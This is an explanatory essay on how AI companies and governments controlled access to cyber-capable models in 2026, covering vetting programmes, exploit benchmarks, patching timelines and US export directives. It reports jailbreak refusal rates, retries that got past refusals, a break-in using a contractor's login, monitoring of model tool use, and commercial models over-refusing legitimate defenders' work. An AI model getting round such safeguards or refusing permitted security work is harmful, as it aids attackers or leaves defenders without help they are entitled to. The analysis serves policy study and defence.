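On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, which was then unreleased. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all the model's tool use.

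OpenAI settled on the Critical rating by 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A perfect score can mean that a model has seen the answers in training, so OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 more recent V8 flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in that test, and found and used two zero-days while doing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes tests led by human experts, in which the model broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

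Outside testing is consistent with the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests Irregular worked on with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hard challenges based on real systems, against 34 for Sol. Still, OpenAI decided the rating, under rules it wrote. The company had a reason to avoid the rating, which brought delays and extra costs, but an alarming rating is also good publicity for a company that sells security tools.

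The delay caused by the rating is hard to separate from the one that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger training runs for Astra's successors longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

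According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra went on general release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. On OpenAI's set of attempted jailbreaks, the public version itself refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, Sol. At that rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, monitors accounts over time, and makes the model stricter for accounts it considers high-risk, which creates a kind of tier below ordinary access.

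The limits on defenders have lasted much longer than the delay. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to admit Blue members later. In November, most Blue members still had to use Astra with its standard safeguards, although OpenAI was adding more organisations and researchers to the early tests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses.

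### Anthropic's two programmes and the November pause

Anthropic initially came much closer to denying access by default, limiting Mythos Preview in April to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way. The programme, Project Glasswing, gives its members abilities that Anthropic's public models might block, and some members have used it to find serious flaws in widely used software.

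Security professionals outside that group can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is meant to reduce the blocks on legitimate security work. The burdens the engineer techtipsy complained of are much like those OpenAI's applicants face.

Anthropic chose the first members of its programme, while OpenAI invited anyone to verify themselves and promised to expand from there. By November the two approaches had become more alike, with OpenAI choosing the first users of GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic offering a route for people who had not been on its original list. Both companies bar ordinary customers from asking for malware or for help hiding from security software. Google now does something similar through its Fairwind Program. Shao reported that it offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

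On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse by customers improve.

Anthropic's pause goes further than OpenAI's handling of Astra, which the public could use with strict safeguards within days of its Critical rating. The pause also makes vetting more important, because if Anthropic finishes a stronger model before its filters are good enough, approved users may be the only customers who can get it. A security team that fails the check would then have no access to the model, whereas a team refused in the spring could still use the filtered version.

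Pausing until a better filter is ready could also help defenders as much as it hinders attackers, because many mistaken blocks come from making a weak filter very cautious. But the attackers Anthropic is worried about can still buy access to other companies' models in the meantime.

### Researchers who lost access

In August, five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked their membership of Trusted Access for Cyber. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one researcher that the problem was "on our end". A deliberate crackdown had seemed possible because OpenAI was tightening security after the Hugging Face break-in.

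OpenAI's guide describes what is probably the same episode. The company had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and asked those users to reapply under the current rules, but did not promise to readmit them. OpenAI therefore seems to have removed these users because its checks on them had been faulty, which is more reassuring than a purge of unwelcome researchers. It was still a poor way to treat people who had done nothing wrong, and who may have been working privately with a software maker on an unfixed flaw.

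Five people are too few to show how often this happens, but the episode shows that a researcher can do little about it. A security company with an account manager can ask what went wrong, while an individual can only fill in a form or contact a support team that can't change the result.

### The power to choose defenders

A wider objection is that AI companies now choose who may do advanced security research. Axios has called Anthropic and OpenAI "cybersecurity's kingmakers" in a headline. In principle, OpenAI has tried to avoid this role. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted clear, objective criteria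 that a largely automated system could apply.

Objective criteria would help, but applicants also need to know what the criteria are and why they failed. OpenAI has a decent reason for withholding some of this, because a full explanation of a refusal would show impostors how to pass next time. It could make the process fairer without helping impostors by letting a reviewer outside the sales and product teams look at disputed cases.

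The companies also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI sells a tool that finds and fixes software flaws, and it also decides which rival security firms may use its best models. Independent researchers sometimes investigate the AI companies themselves, as Hacktron did when it used Claude to break into OpenAI. A company could turn away researchers likely to embarrass it, and outsiders could not tell this from ordinary caution. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done so.

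AI companies can see how people use their models and can close an account in minutes. This makes them the obvious first choice to vet applicants, even if they shouldn't make the final decision about who gets access.

The first members of OpenAI's programme were mostly large companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 companies that had signed up by April, all of them American and eight of them banks or investment firms. Giving access to large companies makes some sense under the theory of differential access, since an attack on a large bank would hurt many people and the bank can keep a dangerous tool secure. But the large companies could already afford good security teams. The list also included a few smaller specialists, such as SpecterOps and iVerify.

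Smaller organisations have received other kinds of help. In April OpenAI named four specialist security firms as the first recipients of its $10 million grant programme. In September it committed $1 billion, through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. Part of that sum is access to OpenAI's own product, at a price OpenAI sets. Training and support may help a hospital with one IT manager more than cheaper access would, because a list of flaws is no use unless someone has time to fix them.

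Independent researchers can join Daybreak Blue if they pass the checks and can pay for a plan and a key. The cost is modest for a professional in a rich country but less so for a student or a volunteer. Independent researchers have more difficulty getting the strongest models, because OpenAI approves organisations for GPT-6 Cyber. A freelancer who finds serious flaws in open-source software may be more useful to the public than a bank's testing team, but has far fewer contracts and controls to show an AI company.

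For researchers outside the United States, access to Daybreak depends on their location as well as their record. By June OpenAI had partnerships with seven other countries, including Canada, Germany and Japan, and with EU institutions, but it won't approve anyone in a region where Daybreak is closed. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government applicants go through the same vetting as commercial ones, so public agencies have no automatic right to join. Some of the researchers who can't join will use open-weight models, as Hugging Face's responders did. Those models are usually weaker, but nobody can revoke access to a copy on a researcher's own machine.

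### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

An outside group reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release by using a contractor's credentials and information gathered online, according to uptospeed's *Anthropic's most dangerous AI model just fell into the wrong hands*, which summarises news reports. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected.

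In its statement, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating but did not confirm the break-in. If the report is right, the limited release failed on its first day. Choosing members carefully would not have prevented this, because the group did not have to apply and needed only the login of someone who already had access.

The controls OpenAI later adopted address this weakness. A hardware key would have stopped someone who had only the contractor's password, and a list of permitted internet addresses would have blocked logins from unknown networks. Neither would stop a contractor who lends their access to friends, or an intruder who works from the contractor's computer. Anthropic could also have given the contractor access only to what the job required.

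The risk of a leak grows with the number of members. Suppose a company admits 50 organisations and each has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 40 percent. For 500 organisations, it is more than 99 percent. The true chance per member may be higher or lower, but a company with hundreds of members in its programme should expect a leak eventually and needs to detect it quickly. This is a strong argument for limiting the most dangerous models to a small group. Less dangerous models can go to many more people, because a leak would give an attacker little they couldn't get elsewhere.

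A leaked login is much less serious than stolen weights because the company can cancel it and may have a record of everything the intruder asked for. If the intruder asked for exploits, the company could use that record to decide which flaws to report to the software's makers first.

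## How long a head start lasts for defenders

Giving defenders a model first is useful if they can fix flaws before attackers are able to find the same ones. For a given system, that requires:

time to find the flaw + time to write the patch + time to install it < head start

The head start is the time between when defenders first use a capability and when attackers get an equal one. Suppose it lasts 150 days, and the makers of a browser and of a hospital device each need 20 days to find a flaw and 45 to write and test a patch. Browsers update themselves, so nearly all users have the patch 10 days later. Hospitals take 240 days to install theirs, because they have to test it and find a time when each device is not in use.

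| Days | Browser | Hospital device |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 20 | 20 |
| Writing the patch | 45 | 45 |
| Installing it | 10 | 240 |
| Total | 75 | 305 |
| Result with a 150-day head start | 75 days to spare | 155 days too late |

Even if a better model helped the maker find and fix the flaw on the first day, hospitals would still finish installing the patch 90 days too late.

A defender's head start begins when it gets the model. A browser maker that waited 90 days for approval would need 75 days but have only 60 left. Such waits are realistic. In November, most Daybreak Blue members were still waiting for a less restricted Astra.

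### What a patch gives away

Attackers may not need a model as capable as the defenders' once a patch is out. They can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed and work out the flaw, which is much easier than finding it from scratch.

Suppose this takes three days. The browser's patch comes out on day 65, so anyone who installs it on day 75 is exposed for a week. The hospital device is exposed from day 68 to day 305, which is 237 days instead of 155. The maker can't solve this by withholding the patch, because the device would then be unprotected when attackers catch up.

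The maker can delay explaining the flaw. By convention, researchers publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if it is ready sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A flaw patched on day 89 could therefore stay unexplained until about day 134, nearly the whole of a 150-day head start. Anthropic's own policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, allows a longer delay if the patch is unusually hard to install. Delaying the details helps less with open-source software, because anyone can read the changed code.

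AI is making it faster to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Hacktron's researchers built one overnight once they had access to a newer Claude model. Open-weight models were much worse at this in the summer. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, used ExploitBench, the test built from known Chrome flaws. The strongest models turned an average of 20 of the 41 flaws into exploits that could run any code the attacker wanted. Kimi K3, then a new Chinese model whose weights were about to be released, produced none. An attacker who depended on it would probably have gained little from seeing a Chrome patch, though skilled people have long turned patches into exploits by hand.

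### How far open-weight models trail

How long attackers must wait depends on who they are. Someone who uses an approved person's access, as a group reportedly did with Mythos Preview, doesn't wait at all, and a rival developer can shorten the wait by distilling the model or stealing its weights. States may already have capable agents. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US defence consultancy Booz Allen, says suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August.

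Defenders' head start is easiest to measure against ordinary criminals, who can download open-weight models as soon as developers publish them. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* cites estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones.

Tests of cyber skill give similar figures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open models with closed ones in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for the research group Epoch AI. The newest result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026.

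| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Closed model it matched | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Test networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New, harder test networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 | AISI |

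The 150 days in the example are therefore about right. The lag was longer in 2025, when AISI measured 6 to 10 months, but it seems to have changed little since the summer. In July, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now caught up with a closed model that came out after that jump.

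One of the new test networks, Doing Life, simulates a small company with antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro broke all the way through it in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The one-run difference is not meaningful, but the similar results are bad news for defenders. Each successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but ran Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi refused nothing.

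Neither model solved Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6 Astra solves every time. Astra went on general release on 3 September. If open models stay four to seven months behind, an open model should be able to solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027.

The lag varies so much between tasks that a single figure for it is misleading. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, AISI's older test network, once in ten attempts, less than four months after AISI reported the first success by any model. That July, it still could not complete any of the Chrome exploits. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model much more reliable than earlier open models over long attacks, but reported no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of challenges.

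Attackers can also use more than one model. dualuse's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports tests on ten simulated targets in which DeepSeek V4-Pro and another open model, GLM 5.1, tended to approach problems differently. Together they matched Claude Opus 4.7, which neither could do alone. Ten targets is a small sample, and the pair used twice as many tokens as either model alone. But the result suggests comparing one open model with one closed model overstates the head start.

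### What early access has found and fixed

The best results have come from companies that repair their own software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, 14 of them of high severity. Mythos Preview then helped Mozilla find the 271 flaws that it fixed in a single version. Almost a hundred engineers set aside other work to deal with them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington*. Mozilla released the fixes in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it was probably faster than the browser maker in the example, but few organisations could spare that many engineers.

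About 50 partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the programme's first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical severity. Outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws the partners have fixed, because companies often patch their own products without announcing it.

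Information is much better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had collected 37,966 possible flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 valid. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, most of them without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629 flaws.

That is about one patch for every eight reports. In May the figure for serious flaws was 75 of 530, or one in seven. Anthropic said then that the number was low because most reports were recent, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers had too much to do. It expected many more patches within the usual 90 days. Those 90 days have long passed for the reports sent by May, but the overall share has not improved. The comparison is imperfect, because the November figure includes minor flaws and thousands of newer reports. Still, maintainers' lack of time now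 looks like a much better explanation than it did in May.

Schneier drew harsher conclusions in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it strange that so few flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, the head start was never as large as Anthropic suggested, because attackers could already use models that were about as good. The Firefox results are evidence against his claim about Mythos, but they aren't conclusive, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

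VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), including 15 new ones between early September and early November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traced the lower total to VulnCheck's use of a public list in which Anthropic marks 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic's total of 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never answered its report. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that this broader count stood at 421 in September, so it rose by 208 in about two months, compared with 15 in VulnCheck's count.

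Even at the faster rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch everything in the other 4,458 reports. They won't have to patch everything, since many of those reports are duplicates or describe minor bugs or things that aren't flaws, but somebody has to read each report to determine whether it needs a patch.

### Maintainers with too many reports

curl, a program that countless other programs use to transfer data, shows what this work is like. By VulnCheck's count, its maintainers had published 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. The other nine were waiting. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, where attackers can read them too. The project has effectively given up the private repair period for lesser flaws because it has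 too many reports to handle.

Claude's severity ratings are too high to be much use to maintainers deciding what to fix first. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same flaws.

In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to slow its reporting. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company also lacks the capacity to check all its findings, so it sends unreviewed reports directly to projects that volunteer for them. This shortens the wait but leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service's information page, acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can manage.

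Waiting also has drawbacks. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so some of the checking was wasted. The confirmed flaws in Anthropic's queue also form a list that an intruder would want to steal.

Reports are more likely to lead to patches when there are fewer of them and someone has checked each one. KIberblick's small scanning project has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, with proof attached to every report, and KIberblick says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. KIberblick is praising its own method, and 120 reports are easier to handle than 5,000, but 80 percent is far higher than Anthropic's one in eight.

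Companies with paid programmers can also move faster than volunteers. Anthropic says customers of its code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks, using a model weaker than Mythos. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. Judging by the numbers, it should probably do so quickly.

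### Getting patches installed

A patch protects a system only once someone installs it, and that can take a long time. Hacktron got into OpenAI's forum through a flaw whose fix had been available for about a year, longer than the hospital's 240 days.

Finding more flaws means more patches to install. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. A customer who tests every patch before installing it then has much more work and may fall further behind.

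Governments have started to demand faster patching. In June 2026, CISA cut some of its patching deadlines for US civilian federal agencies to three days. An office can meet such a deadline by restarting its computers overnight. But Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that hospitals and utilities need their systems running day and night, and that installing every patch would disrupt them, often for no benefit.

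Attackers ignore most flaws. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found evidence that attackers had used two. Its count misses attacks that nobody noticed and is weak evidence about flaws that are still secret. A hospital that knew which two mattered could leave most of the others until its next scheduled maintenance, but it can't know for certain, so it has to guess from what attackers are doing elsewhere.

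The hospital can also protect a device without patching it. Suppose it needs 10 days to move the device to a separate network that only a few machines can reach. It doesn't have to wait for the maker to write a patch, or even to find the flaw, so it finishes 140 days before the head start ends. The device remains vulnerable to anyone who gets onto that network, but an attacker would have to break through another defense first.

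The best models are also expensive to run. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a budget that covers 500 systems with a smaller model would cover 20 with Mythos. They compare this to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions. The comparison is fair for routine work such as sorting alerts, which a smaller model can often do. But for a difficult search of code that millions of people use, Mythos could easily be worth the price.

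### Open-weight models as a tool for defenders

Price is one reason for defenders to use open-weight models. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents. An organisation can also run an open model on its own machines, keep its data there, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Hugging Face's responders needed an open model when commercial models refused their requests.

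ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that most countries should build their cyber defence on open models rather than treat them as a fallback. Nobody can predict who will be attacked next, so no list of approved defenders will include everyone who needs to be on it. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta has almost no way to join Glasswing and would have to defend itself with whatever is publicly available.

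This is a strong argument about who is left out, but the think tank goes too far in saying that Chinese open models have disproved the assumption behind restricting access. The restrictions were always likely to delay the spread of these skills rather than stop it, and by AISI's measurements they still delay it by about five months.

Publishing the weights of an equally capable model ends the head start for all defenders at once, because the developer can't withdraw the model and users can remove its safeguards. Such models often have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals simply by trying again.

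A developer could sell access to a model for some months before publishing its weights, which would give defenders time to use it first. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. But this did little for defenders, because the October version did not refuse attackers' requests either.

Large security teams with vetted access gain little from a published model that is five months behind the one they have. Publication mainly helps attackers and those defenders who can't get into the access programmes. These defenders can use the model to read logs and check their own code, but many have trouble installing the patches they already have, and the model can't give a hospital, for example, the time to install them. Attackers don't have that problem, so publishing the most capable models probably helps them more than defenders in the first months. Once the weights are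 public, though, a defender who refuses to use them gives up the benefits without reducing the danger.

### Attack and defence in the long run

Anthropic expects AI to favour defenders eventually, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they patch them. Developers will be able to search their code for flaws before releasing it, so many will never reach users. A software maker also has an advantage over attackers because it has the source code and the people who wrote it, and a single fix can protect everyone who uses the program. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was optimistic because defenders had got these AI abilities first.

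Those who expect attackers to benefit more tend to focus on organisations rather than code. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that attackers have direct financial or strategic reasons to adopt AI and face few obstacles, while many defenders lack money, expertise or trust in the new tools. Evan Peña, a founder of the security company Armadin, told the Inquirer that a target could now face "1,000 Evan Peñas". Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to governments, wants the United States to speed up its work on both attack and defence and set binding deadlines for critical infrastructure.

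How long a defender's head start lasts depends largely on whether a program's flaws run out. Suppose a program has 300 flaws, and each new model finds 80 percent of those that remain. The first search leaves 60. If programmers add code with 50 new flaws before each later search, the second search leaves 22, the third leaves about 14, and the number settles at around 12. An attacker needs only one of these, but has to find a flaw the defender's model missed.

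Firefox has not yet reached that stage. The later search with Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws as the search with Opus 4.6, so the earlier model had missed most of what was there. If the next few models find steadily fewer flaws in the same code, that will be good evidence for Anthropic's view. If they keep finding hundreds, defenders will have to race attackers to find and fix new flaws each time a model is released.

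If models approach code differently, an attacker with a weaker model might still find some of the 12 flaws that a stronger one missed. Defenders can reduce this risk by searching with several models, including the open ones that attackers are likely to use, but they would then have even more reports to check.

The optimists are probably right about software like browsers, whose makers can search every change for flaws and deliver a patch within days. They are much less convincing about equipment that stays in use for ten or twenty years. Some of its makers have gone out of business, so nobody will patch the flaws a model finds in their products.

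## What governments can do about access

Until June 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves who could use a cyber-capable model. On 2 June the US government invited them to share that decision, and ten days later it used export law to cut off access to two models for people abroad. Governments have other options, though several are still only bills or proposals.

| Option | Example and status | Who enforces it | Cost to defenders | How attackers could still get the capability |
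|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave access to companies | Daybreak, Project Glasswing (company rules) | The companies | Refusals with little chance of appeal | Stolen logins, less careful companies |
| Common vetting standards | A think tank's access levels (proposal) | Nobody yet | One wrong refusal could apply everywhere | One false identity could work everywhere |
| Government testing before release | US executive order (in force, voluntary) | Nobody; companies opt in | A wait of up to 30 days | Developers that don't take part |
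| Licensing or approval | MONITOR Act (bill) | A new US regulator | A wait for approval | Foreign models, stolen weights |
| Export controls | June directive on Claude models (withdrawn) | US Commerce Department | Defenders abroad lose the model | Proxy accounts, foreign models |
| Limits on open weights | A possible US ban; the abandoned 2025 rule on model weights exempted open models | Federal agencies, against companies in the US | Loss of models they can run themselves | Copies already downloaded |
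| Public help for defenders | Parts of the executive order (in force) | Federal agencies | Staff time | Does not restrict attackers |
| Security duties and liability | EU AI Act (law), California's suit (pending), SAFE AI Act (draft) | Regulators and courts | Possibly stricter filters | Developers beyond the courts' reach |

Governments can let AI companies decide who gets access to their models, which requires no new law. But companies know less than governments do about who the attackers are and which systems a country can't do without, and one company's restrictions can't stop an attacker from using a less careful rival's model.

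### Government previews before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a voluntary process run partly by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber skills. A developer can ask whether a model in development will count. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government can choose together.

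The order bars interpreting this process as a mandatory licence. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck argued in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that a president would need Congress to go further, because existing law gave no obvious way to make companies submit their models.

A preview could shorten defenders' head start. In the earlier example, a browser maker needed 75 days to find and fix a flaw and distribute the patch, and attackers caught up after 150 days. If the preview delayed the maker's access by the full 30 days, the maker would still finish with 45 days to spare. The fix for the hospital device would arrive 185 days too late instead of 155. The preview would cause no delay if it took place while the developer was still running its own tests.

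Agencies finished the detailed framework in early August, but the White House showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about being left out. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) feared that the government was quietly deciding who gets ahead.

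Governments have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could train their models to look harmless on published ones. That doesn't justify hiding the rules on who qualifies as a trusted partner, how long a review takes or how a company can challenge the result. Defenders waiting for a model need this information, which would be of little use to attackers.

The government had a more open way of testing models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

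Britain's AISI does similar work and publishes many of its results. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Its reports give defenders the best public evidence of how soon attackers will have a given skill. But AISI relies on developers' cooperation, so a developer can avoid this kind of testing by refusing, and people who download an open-weight model can use it whatever the tests find.

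### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person", wherever they were located.

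US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The letter therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States as well as to customers abroad.

The US government's letter required a licence for access by foreign persons, a term whose definition excludes lawful US residents. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the letter as an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and some later accounts repeated this as if it were the letter's wording. The difference had little practical effect because Anthropic had no licence and could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

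Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, also based on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The two reports most likely differ because the letter named the risk the law requires but gave no evidence for it. An official told Axios that the administration acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

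The evidence for urgency looks weak. Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account of the jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested eight other models on the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, and all of them could produce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but it said CAISI's researchers also judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

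### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching certain countries' military intelligence services.

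The main legal difficulty is that customers who use Fable 5 receive its answers but not the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

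The government's best reply is probably that selling a model's answers may amount to handing over the technology if a foreign company can use them to copy the model, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule explicitly leaves out compiled programs, even though someone with enough patience can reconstruct source code from them. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make access to a model an export when it doesn't do so for a program.

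The letter was also unusually broad. The regulation concerns military intelligence services in a specified group of countries, but the letter applied equally to civilians in countries such as Canada. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the department had followed the act's process of consulting other agencies and giving public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

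The directive would have had a stronger legal basis if it had covered only the weights. Anyone who receives the weights has the technology itself, as does an employee who works on them directly. An American company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether access is an export.

### How the controls ended

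The government restored access in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* cited reports that about 100 organisations got the model back. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

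On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that exports of the models no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had built a stricter filter and promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

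Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to domestic and international partners. A licence was no longer required, but the company was still consulting the government about which defenders abroad could have the model.

Some determined attackers would have lost little during those 18 days, because they could have used another company's model. If Anthropic had managed to block only foreigners, people who already bought access through proxy services could have kept using Fable 5. Defenders who had built Mythos 5 into their work had to stop using it.

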